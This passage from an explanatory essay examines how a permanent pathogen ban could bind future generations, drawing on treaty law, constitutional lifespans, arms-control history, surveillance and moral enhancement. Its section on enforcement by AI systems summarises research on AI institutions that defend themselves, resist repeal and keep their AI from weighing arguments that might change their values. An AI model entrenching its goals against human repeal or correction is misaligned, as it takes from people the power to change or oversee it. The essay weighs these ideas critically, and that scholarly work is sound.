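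People also take more care of a resource that they might inherit. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (2021), Chang, Kristensen and colleagues gave some players a 50 per cent chance of being in the group that received the pool next. These players cooperated more, unless they heard recordings of people chatting. The researchers suggest that the sounds made the group seem larger and the players' own chance of benefiting seem smaller. If so, overlap between generations may encourage people to protect the next few decades but give them much less reason to protect people living two centuries from now.

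### From pools to rare catastrophes

The successors in these experiments are not much like people who will live in two hundred years. In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, which used a similar game, the "next generation" was four people who took part about seven days later. The sums were often small too. Balmford and colleagues paid a bonus of at most a dollar, and it is hard to know whether a player who was generous to strangers with so little at stake would also give up a cure that might save her child.

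One reason the games may underestimate compliance is that a player who empties the pool loses nothing, whereas a government that allows a dangerous experiment puts its own citizens at risk.

But in these games, taking too much always empties the pool permanently and harms the next group, whereas breaking an agreement about existential risk usually harms nobody. If forbidden research carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per century, ten centuries of violations would pass safely about 90 per cent of the time. People might take that record as proof that their ancestors had worried too much, a temptation that the players in these games never faced.

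The games were also short. The simulated pools with full voting had an 84 per cent chance of lasting 15 generations. If pools kept failing at the same rate, only about three in ten would last 100 generations, or about 3,000 years at 30 years per generation. A level of cooperation that looks excellent in an experiment may therefore be far too low for the long periods that matter most for existential risk.

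Finally, median voting works because a moderate majority can overrule a few extreme players. A vote on the pathogen treaty cannot do this unless someone can make the losing side comply, because a single laboratory might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 200 countries each had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping the treaty, the chance that all of them would keep it is only about 13 per cent. The treaty is therefore closer to the version of the game in which two of the five players ignored the vote than to the one in which every pool survived.

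## How long treaties and constitutions have held

Constitutions and treaties provide a longer record than experimental games, which end within hours or days. For centuries, people have used them to set rules for their successors, and a few of those rules cover weapons that could kill a large part of humanity.

### The lifespan of constitutions

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced the constitutions of almost every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 they counted, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. They estimate that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that only 19 per cent reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years, which is also the limit Jefferson proposed for laws.

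The average life of a constitution ranges from about 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones, using later data from the same project, counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, with a mean life of 43 years. Even a very old constitution can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

If constitutions kept ending at the average rate of their first fifty years, only about 1 in 770 would last two hundred years. The true share is probably higher, because the risk of replacement seems to fall at around fifty years, but too few constitutions have lasted that long to measure the drop well.

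Elkins and his colleagues think the main danger comes from presidents and prime ministers who want more power than the constitution allows them, especially during a crisis. In their statistical model, a coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would end, and defeat in war raised it by about half. The constitution's design also mattered. The risk was about 43 per cent lower where courts could review laws, and ease of amendment made a larger difference. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

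*Norway's Enduring Constitution*, from the Comparative Constitutions Project, explains that easy amendment helps a constitution last because people who cannot adjust it to new circumstances have to replace it. The legal scholars Versteeg and Zackin find that many drafters already rely more on detailed rules and easy amendment than on entrenching broad principles. However, the evidence linking easy amendment to longer-lasting constitutions is only a correlation. Politicians who trust one another may choose easy procedures and also be less inclined to replace the constitution. The United States has also kept the same constitution since 1789, although it is notoriously hard to amend.

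A constitution can also survive while people remove its most important rules. Elkins and colleagues mention presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who secured amendments that let them run for re-election, ending limits on their own time in office while the constitutions stayed in force. Rules can also outlast their constitution, since the drafters of a new one usually copy a good deal from the old. For the pathogen treaty, the important thing is that the ban survives, whether in that treaty or in another document.

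Mexico's one-term limit for presidents is a hopeful example of a single rule that has lasted. The limit is in the constitution of 1917, and no president has served a second term since. Congress relaxed it in the 1920s for Álvaro Obregón, who won the 1928 election but was assassinated before he could take office, and Congress later restored it. Elkins and his colleagues attribute the rule's survival to Mexicans' great respect for their constitution. It also helps that everyone would notice a president who refused to leave, whereas a government could hide a laboratory for decades.

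### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some drafters try to protect a rule by forbidding anyone to amend it. In *Whose constitution?*, Tremmel (2019) reports a study by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who found such clauses in 28 per cent of 735 past and present constitutions. No country has ever had a wholly unamendable constitution. The clauses protect the system of government more often than basic rights. More than a hundred constitutions protect a republic this way, and a few protect a monarchy.

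The best-known example of a constitutional limit on amendment is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949. It forbids any amendment that would affect the division of the country into federal states, their role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters remembered 1933, when the German parliament used its power of amendment to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

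Germans could still get rid of the clause. Article 146 provides that the Basic Law will lapse when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect, and in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether Article 79(3) would limit what that new constitution could contain. Judges can also interpret the clause narrowly. In 1970 the court upheld an amendment that allowed secret telephone tapping and let a body appointed by parliament review it in place of the courts. Three of the eight judges dissented because they thought the amendment breached the protected principles.

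Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law has lasted longer than most entire constitutions. It probably works best against gradual erosion, since a government that wanted to abolish democracy would have to break the constitution openly or persuade the public to replace it. It would do much less to stop people who were willing to do either. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade all amendment for ten years, but the country had replaced it by 1831.

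Drafters may also choose the wrong things to protect. An editorial in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2017) warns that framers, like ordinary lawmakers, may entrench protections for powerful interests. The United States Constitution, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Congress's ban took effect as soon as the clause expired. If the clause had been permanent, later Americans would have had to either keep allowing the imports or break with their constitution.

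### How a treaty binds later governments

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the main international rules on treaties. It treats the parties as lasting states, so their obligations survive a change of government, as public debts do. A new government may not cite its own country's laws as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

States that sign treaties sometimes disappear. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its treaties on nuclear weapons. But Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had Soviet warheads on their soil, and other governments spent several years persuading them to give these up and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

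Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a party leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties consent. The members of the pathogen treaty could together abolish it, even though its drafters meant it to last forever. A single member would find it harder to leave because the treaty has no exit clause. Article 56 lets a party withdraw from such a treaty only if the negotiators intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give twelve months' notice.

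In 1997, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed. North Korea later resumed submitting reports under the covenant, but it is widely considered to violate the rights the covenant protects.

The researchers who hope to cure a new disease might appeal to Article 62, which deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied this test strictly to Hungary, which wanted to abandon a 1977 treaty in which it and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build dams on the Danube. Hungary cited political upheaval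 and new environmental knowledge, among other changes. The court held that the new knowledge was not completely unforeseen and that the treaty was still in force.

The researchers' country would probably lose for the same reason, since anyone who signs a treaty on pathogens can foresee new diseases. But Hungary never built its dam, even after the ruling that its treaty was still binding, so such a ruling does not ensure a country will carry out the treaty.

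Most treaties are easier to leave than the pathogen treaty. *The Continent of International Law* (2016), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, examines a random sample of 234 treaties and finds that a majority have a withdrawal clause. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals since 1945 from some 5,400 treaties with three or more parties. Many of these treaties have dozens of members, so any one member seldom leaves. Helfer also argues that states may accept more demanding commitments if they know they can leave. An exit clause could therefore make a treaty on existential risk more demanding at first but less reliable later.

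### Treaties on biological and nuclear weapons

The table gives the terms of five arms treaties.

| Treaty | In force from | Duration | Notice to leave | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 25 years, then unlimited | 3 months | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Unlimited | 3 months | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 | Unlimited | 6 months | Ended in 2019 |
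| Landmine convention | 1999 | Unlimited | 6 months | In force, without five former members |
| New START | 2011 | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Expired in February 2026 |

All of these treaties except the landmine convention let a state leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give a reason, but because it judges this for itself, no one else has the power to reject that reason.

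The Biological Weapons Convention is the most similar real treaty to the invented pathogen treaty. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no protective or peaceful purpose. It therefore allows the kind of medical research that the invented treaty forbids, which makes violations harder to recognise, and it has no inspectors. No state withdrew in its first fifty years, but the Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

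The number of withdrawals is a poor guide to whether governments are complying with a treaty, because a government that intends to cheat may prefer to stay in. A good compliance record can also mean that the treaty required little. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because they would have done much the same without them. The United States, for example, had given up its biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Doubts about the weapons' military value may explain its later restraint as much as the treaty does.

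Fifty years is too short to show that a treaty will last for centuries. A treaty with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year will probably last fifty years (a 61 per cent chance), but it has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting two hundred.

The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five states to have nuclear weapons, let their successors decide how long it should last. After 25 years, a majority of the parties could extend it either indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package that included commitments on disarmament and stronger reviews. States without nuclear weapons could then no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, but the ones in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

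By the end of 2025, North Korea was the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 but suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice, claiming that it had only one more day to wait, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The other parties have never settled whether it left lawfully.

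The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had one withdrawal in 55 years, a very good record by ordinary standards. Its members' combined membership totals between eight and nine thousand years, which makes the rate roughly one withdrawal per 8,500 years of membership. At that rate, a treaty with 190 members would still lose four or five of them over two hundred years. The world has so far survived North Korea's departure, but the pathogen treaty might not survive even one member leaving to make the forbidden organisms.

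Two arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow suggest that a treaty's written duration may matter less than relations between its parties, since both were failing before they formally ended. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had no end date, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. It ended after 31 years in force, when the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. In 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits either. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, had a ten-year term. The two governments extended it in 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and since the text allowed only one extension, the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after 15 years in force.

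### Leaving the landmine convention

The convention against anti-personnel mines, signed in Ottawa in 1997, is a harder test of whether treaties of unlimited duration last, because members had to destroy weapons that many armies considered useful. More than 160 states joined. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

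These states had belonged to the convention for only about 13 to 22 years. Many of the politicians and voters who supported leaving were old enough to remember joining, so generational change does not explain the decision. The states had given up mines when they felt fairly safe and wanted them back once they felt threatened. Even if future generations are no less faithful than present ones, a permanent treaty has to survive every period of fear, including those in which its original supporters would have changed their minds.

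The convention also restricts withdrawal when states are most tempted to leave. If a member is at war when its six months' notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. This rule stopped Ukraine from withdrawing, so in July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for. A restriction on leaving during an emergency may therefore be least effective in the emergencies it was written for.

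Destroying the weapons did not prevent rearmament either. Finland had eliminated about a million mines by the end of 2015, but it still had the factories and skills to make more. Their destruction only made rearming slower and more expensive, and perhaps harder to do by surprise. The signatories of the pathogen treaty would face the same problem if later scientists could recreate the organisms from published knowledge.

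The landmine convention is a limited guide to how well a ban on contagious pathogens would hold. A government that feels threatened has less selfish reason to keep a ban on mines, because mines stay where soldiers put them, while pathogens can spread back to the country that releases them. The great majority of the convention's members also stayed in, so the five withdrawals did not cause a general collapse.

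### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, have drafted a treaty specifically to prevent an existential catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of AI that would greatly surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training any AI system using more than 10^24 computing operations, restrict research that would make such training easier, and put large groups of AI chips under inspection. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces it.

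The draft has no end date, but the researchers do not expect the halt to last forever. They want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think may take decades. Some arms treaties have lasted that long, so this aim is more modest than keeping a ban on pathogens for two hundred years, but it depends on somebody solving the safety problem in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues propose an AI agreement whose parties would meet for a review every three years, more often than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because AI changes quickly. A technical body could adjust definitions and limits, but an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, could veto its changes. Only the council could amend the main text, and only by consensus. Scher and colleagues think this would protect the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it.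 But either country could also keep a bad rule in place, and later citizens of every other member state could only recommend changes.

The exit terms are much stricter than those of earlier treaties. As in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to give twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to move its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips to places the council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

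A state that left the treaty would still not be free to build superintelligence. If credible evidence showed that it was trying to, members could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The same would apply to states that had never joined. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so this clause could not oblige an outsider to accept an attack. The draft relies instead on a broad reading of the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which allows members to strike before the danger has appeared.

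Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a state that has left an agreement. They acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's programme. For parties that want stronger guarantees, they suggest switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. With such devices, the agreement would depend less on whether a later government felt obliged to keep it and more on whether that government could get around the hardware.

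## Which means of binding are permissible

Chips that stop working unless other countries renew their licences could hold a later government to an agreement it wanted to leave. Thorstad asked whether people may bind their successors in such ways, but did not answer. The signatories of the pathogen treaty could also use milder methods, like explaining the danger, rewarding compliance or entrenching the ban in law. They might consider harsher ones, such as watching everyone who could make the organism, altering people so that nobody wants to make it, or building machines that enforce the ban for ever.

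### Four tests

A measure should be justifiable to the people it binds, which for a contractualist means that none of them could reasonably reject it. The philosopher Bernard Williams added that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified. For example, if the signatories drugged the water supply to make everyone welcome the treaty, that welcome would not justify it.

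Later people should also be free from domination, which is subjection to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if that person never uses it. Philip Pettit, a leading defender of this idea, holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill. Beckman (2016), in *Power and future people's freedom*, argues that greenhouse gas emissions do not dominate future generations, since being hurt by climate change is different from being subject to earlier people's capacity to interfere. He thinks constitutional law can dominate them under certain conditions. The signatories of the pathogen treaty will be dead and unable to change their minds, so later people have less to fear from them than from whoever controls the system they leave behind.

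Reversibility matters because people two centuries from now may learn things that would have changed the signatories' minds. Some means of binding are harder to reverse than others. A legislature can repeal a law in a day, while rebuilding a closed field of research might take a generation.

Finally, the liberty that people lose should be proportionate to the risk averted. Courts that apply this principle to basic rights usually also ask whether a milder measure would have been enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which small terrorist groups can kill everyone, and a strong world government would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. But the government would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all later times.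 If a future without a catastrophe is worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

The result depends on how long the danger would last. If the same 1 per cent risk returned in each of the next six centuries, and nearly all the value lay beyond them, the expected value without the government would be about 94, slightly less than with it. The case for the government would also be stronger if later people could dissolve it once the danger had passed. But even a favourable total would not be enough to make the government justifiable to everyone, because it could still treat a minority so badly that its members could reasonably reject it.

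### Persuasion and incentives

The signatories could leave a record of the accidents they had seen and the reasons for each limit, and train young scientists to judge the evidence. Later generations would comply because they agreed, and could stop if they changed their minds. This is easy to justify and dominates nobody, but a single unconvinced laboratory might cause a catastrophe.

Explaining a danger can also help to create it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Few of Szilard's colleagues would heed a warning that left out the reason, but giving the reason would spread the knowledge. Signatories to a ban on a deadly organism would have the same difficulty, since fully explaining what makes it deadly might help someone to build it.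 But if they withheld the explanation, later generations could not judge the ban for themselves, and officials who cited secret evidence would be hard to hold accountable. Some of the safest policies may therefore be hard to justify in public.

Education can also turn into indoctrination. One test is whether students hear the best arguments against the ban and remain free to accept them. A school that taught students only to recite the treaty might produce more obedience for a while, but its graduates would be badly prepared to notice a mistake in the treaty.

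Incentives work on people who remain unconvinced by the arguments for a treaty. The signatories could set up a fund that supplies cheap vaccines to countries that comply, or have each country deposit a bond that it loses if it breaks the treaty. Later governments could still choose to break the treaty and lose the vaccines or the bond.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They describe two ways in which such commitments weaken. First, the gains from breaking a promise may grow until the penalty no longer matters. For example, if a country deposits a bond worth 1 per cent of its annual output, and its economy grows by 2 per cent a year while the bond keeps its original value, the bond will be worth only about 0.02 per cent of annual output after two hundred years. Second,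 new people take office, or the same people come to want different things. A country can avoid both problems by removing the forbidden option altogether, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee".

Incentives can be coercive too. A rich country can manage without subsidised vaccines, but a poor country in an epidemic may have no real choice but to accept the terms attached to them. People there could reasonably object to terms that made their children's treatment depend on their government's compliance, especially if they had no influence over that government.

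Institutions can make cheating difficult without attaching a penalty to it. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Someone who wanted to make a forbidden organism would then need help from people who might report the attempt. These controls affect a small part of the population, and a later government could remove them within a few years. They probably offer more safety relative to the liberty they take away than any harsher measure, provided that making the organism still takes scarce skills and equipment, but they would fail if ordinary people could make it at home.

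### Entrenched law

If changing a treaty requires a two-thirds vote of its members, just over a third can keep a ban in place against the wishes of the rest. The majority might accept this for a rule against releasing a deadly organism, since the rule also protects them and their children. They would have more reason to object if the minority could preserve an outdated technical limit.

A veto can also become a means of domination. Suppose a disease is spreading and most countries want a medical exemption. Countries that can block the exemption might demand trade concessions in return for their votes. Patients' lives would then depend on the goodwill of those countries, even though the demands had nothing to do with pathogens.

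Entrenched law fails when officials reinterpret it, break it in secret or replace the document that contains it, as governments have done with most constitutions. This is partly an advantage for later generations, because they can still escape a bad rule if they are determined enough.

But leaving later people without binding rules might not leave them free. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how competition can produce a world almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers seem to have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which won the fights over land. No one decided that humanity should give up hunting and gathering. Similarly, if one country gained a military advantage from engineered pathogens, its rivals might feel forced to develop them too, even if all of them would have preferred a ban.

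Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this kind of future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or defences so good that communities can ignore their competitors. If each condition independently had an even chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in eight. He takes no position on the actual probabilities. An entrenched treaty is a form of coordination, so it might increase the power of later people collectively while reducing the power of each country.

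### Surveillance and force

Bostrom gives the strongest case for going further. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been useful or only moderately harmful, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop every dangerous individual, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely.

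Some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks they may number more than one in a million, which would mean over 8,000 in a population of eight billion. If any of them could make a pandemic pathogen from common materials, threats of punishment would not deter them, so the police would have to stop them before they acted.

Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems classify what each person is doing and send anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. He estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Every country would have to take part, and he compares a state that refused because its constitution protected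 privacy to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that surveillance would be desirable overall. But he thinks it may be unsafe to wait for clear proof of danger. A scientist might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

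Even an honest system would harm many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, it would flag about eight million, or a thousand for each of the 8,000 dangerous people. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one person in ten thousand a year.

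Surveillance on this scale would also give its operators enormous power over everyone. Bostrom warns that despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and that followers of a pernicious ideology might take over a world government and never allow alternatives. He proposes requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and showing each official only what they need to see. These safeguards would reduce domination if the parties stayed independent, but someone who had gained control of the police and the courts might be able to replace all of the parties.

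Any judgement about whether a means of binding is proportionate should include the risk of tyranny. Suppose ordinary inspections reduce the risk from engineered pathogens to 0.5 per cent a century, and universal surveillance would reduce it to 0.1 per cent. If surveillance also carried a 1 per cent chance per century of permanent tyranny, the combined risk would be about 1.1 per cent, more than twice the risk with inspections alone. Surveillance would reduce existential risk overall only if it added less than about a 0.4 per cent chance of permanent tyranny per century. Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in a calm period might make tyranny less likely if it pre-empted a worse one begun in a crisis. But nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and the people who would run the system have an interest in believing estimates that favour it.

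Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the danger that a response to a catastrophic threat will do more harm than good. They object that the study of existential risk relies on the values of a small and unrepresentative group, and that it is "highly risky" to give such a group privileged influence over humanity's fate. They think a wider range of people should decide which risks are worth taking. Bostrom recounts an example that supports their concern. Many scientists joined the American project to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat, and nuclear weapons themselves became a lasting danger.

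A proposal that could win support only among specialists who share one view of the future would be hard to justify to everyone it binds. A wider vote would not make surveillance harmless, though, since a frightened majority might approve it, and it would not show whether a black ball exists. In the pathogen case, the researchers need trained staff and a laboratory, so monitoring laboratories should achieve most of what monitoring homes would, and there is no case for monitoring everyone while that remains true.

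### Shaping what people want

The signatories could try to produce descendants who would keep the agreement without being monitored. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human morality evolved in small groups whose members could harm only a few people nearby. People still care most about those close to them and about the near future, although a few individuals may now be able to kill millions. Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education alone can improve people enough in time. They favour research into drugs or genetic changes that might strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, though they concede that the science is at an early stage. In a 2008 article they argued that such treatments, if safe and effective, should be compulsory, because the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer.

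Persson and Savulescu have also imagined a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the intentions of anyone about to commit a grave wrong, such as murder. The person never notices, and makes every other choice freely. They think this limited loss of freedom could be worth accepting. The bioethicist John Harris objects to moral enhancement that takes away people's freedom to do wrong, because he thinks there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing. From a victim's point of view, that may be a weak reason to leave people free to murder.

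Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would do much to reduce the risk from the most dangerous individuals. If one determined person can destroy civilisation, reducing the number of such people from 8,000 to 4,000 still leaves more than enough. He guesses that halving their number would lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would require one attacker or thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across four tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, then halving the number of potential attackers makes a difference in only about one case in thirteen.

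He is more hopeful about small groups with special power. More peaceful attitudes in a few powerful states could greatly reduce the danger of war, and screening the staff of certain laboratories could give several years of protection while a technology remained difficult to use. Both require much less than altering all of humanity, and people who fail the screening can take up other work.

The case against shaping whole generations goes back at least to C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. A generation that could mould its descendants through eugenics and scientific conditioning would make all later people weaker, however many machines they inherited, because it would have decided what they would be like. He compared traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young ones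 to fly, and the new conditioners to a poultry keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Traditional teachers also lived under the morality they passed on, whereas the conditioners would stand outside it and choose what others would value.

The signatories could reply that they are more like the grown birds, because they accept the ban themselves and want their descendants to value it for the same reasons. This reply answers part of Lewis's objection if they teach those reasons openly, but it is a poor defence of drugs or genetic changes, which would work just as well if the reasons were bad.

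Jürgen Habermas makes a related objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). A child whose parents raise her to be a musician can later argue with them and reject their plans. If they chose her genes for the same purpose, she cannot reject that choice in the same way, and they become partial authors of her life without her agreement. Habermas thinks this upsets the equality between generations. He would still allow genetic changes that prevent serious disease, because parents may assume the child would consent to them.

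Defenders of moral enhancement might claim the same presumed consent, since almost everyone wants to avoid dying in an engineered plague. But the treatment would not cure its recipient of anything. Critics of Habermas also point out that nobody chooses her own genes, and that the effects of some early upbringing are just as hard to undo. This weakens his contrast between genes and education, but it could equally show that parents should be more careful about education.

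Shaping is unusual because its success makes it hard to assess. If people grew up finding the forbidden research repugnant, their contentment with the treaty would not be evidence that the signatories had treated them well. Shaping might also work too broadly. Biologists who came to abhor everything that resembled the forbidden research might refuse to study a dangerous natural virus.

### Enforcement by AI systems

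Gosseries dismissed as far-fetched the idea of intelligent devices that could enforce a rule after their makers had died. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make something similar feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They give a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction as one example of a goal that such systems could preserve.

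They argue that computers can copy information without error and store it in many places, so a detailed description of the ban's purpose could survive for millions of years. AI systems could also apply this description to new cases, whereas a written law depends on judges who may disagree with its drafters. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors have other ideas, but AI systems need not age, as Assadi also notes, and engineers could restore them to an earlier state if their goals changed.

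An institution could also put hard questions to several copies and follow the majority. If each of five copies independently had a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them had drifted would be under 1 per cent. But copies that shared a design flaw might all go wrong together, so Finnveden and his co-authors also suggest giving them different backgrounds.

If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They take no firm view on whether anyone would set one up, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend.

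This possibility undermines an assumption behind much of the debate about binding later generations. Beckman and Gosseries hold that only living people can enforce a law, and Paine took their failure to repeal one as consent. If AI systems enforced the pathogen treaty and controlled enough force to resist interference, everyone alive might want to repeal it but be unable to, so their continued compliance would not be a sign of consent.

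Such enforcement might also spread well beyond pathogens. To be sure of surviving, the institution would have to prevent anyone else from building comparable military or economic strength, or from escaping its control by settling in space. Finnveden and colleagues add that a very conservative institution could keep its AI systems from considering arguments that might change their values, and might even halt progress in philosophy. A ban on a few organisms could therefore require permanent control over human politics and thought. Such control would be out of proportion to the danger from almost any pathogen, and might itself be an existential catastrophe.

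The rule might also be wrong. Suppose a natural virus exceeded the treaty's limit by killing more than 30 per cent of the people it infected. AI systems that followed the text faithfully might stop doctors from studying it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of AI systems that can bind themselves. It suggests research on limiting the power to make commitments and on keeping humans involved.

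*Beyond Existential Risk* warns that bad values and institutions could become permanent this century, and argues that a surviving civilisation would not necessarily correct them. A dictator with AI enforcers might learn what was morally right and not care, or might avoid learning it so that he wouldn't change his mind. Great wealth might not help either, because people who have all they need may spend the surplus on a mistaken ideology. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes "successful alignment to bad values" among the ways AI could lead to totalitarian rule. Whether reliable obedience in an AI enforcer is good therefore depends on the orders it receives.

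Stability can protect good institutions too. Finnveden and colleagues point out that liberal democracy may need some stability to survive in the long run, and they list democratic decision-making among the goals that AI systems could preserve. Whether permanent enforcement is acceptable depends greatly on whether it locks in a particular decision or protects people's ability to make decisions.

### Counting lost options

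Climate scientists have tried to measure how far one generation's choices constrain later ones. In *Lost options commitment*, Martínez Montero, Brede and colleagues (2023) calculate how many ways of meeting a target remain open after people follow a given policy for some decades. Their example target is to keep sea level from rising more than 3 metres at any time in the next 2,000 years. They use a simplified climate model to test 45 long-term strategies, which combine three speeds of cutting emissions, three levels of removing carbon dioxide from the air, and five options for using particles that reflect sunlight, including not using them.

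If the world follows a path of very high emissions until 2050, more than half the 45 strategies fail. On a middle path most still succeed, but all of those rely on removing carbon dioxide or on reflecting sunlight for the full 2,000 years. On a low path that includes carbon removal from about 2075, lost options become available again, and by 2090 all the strategies succeed. A generation can therefore widen its successors' choices as well as narrow them.

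The results depend on the researchers' choices. Martínez Montero and colleagues found that more strategies fail under a stricter sea-level limit or over a longer period, although extending the period beyond about 2,500 years makes little further difference. The measure also weights every strategy equally, even though one that reflects sunlight for two millennia would commit dozens of generations to maintaining it.

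One could apply the same method to the pathogen treaty by listing the ways later people might respond to a new disease and crossing out those that a measure makes impossible. A ban that they can repeal would not permanently rule out any of these responses. Destroying the only samples and records might rule out a fifth of them.

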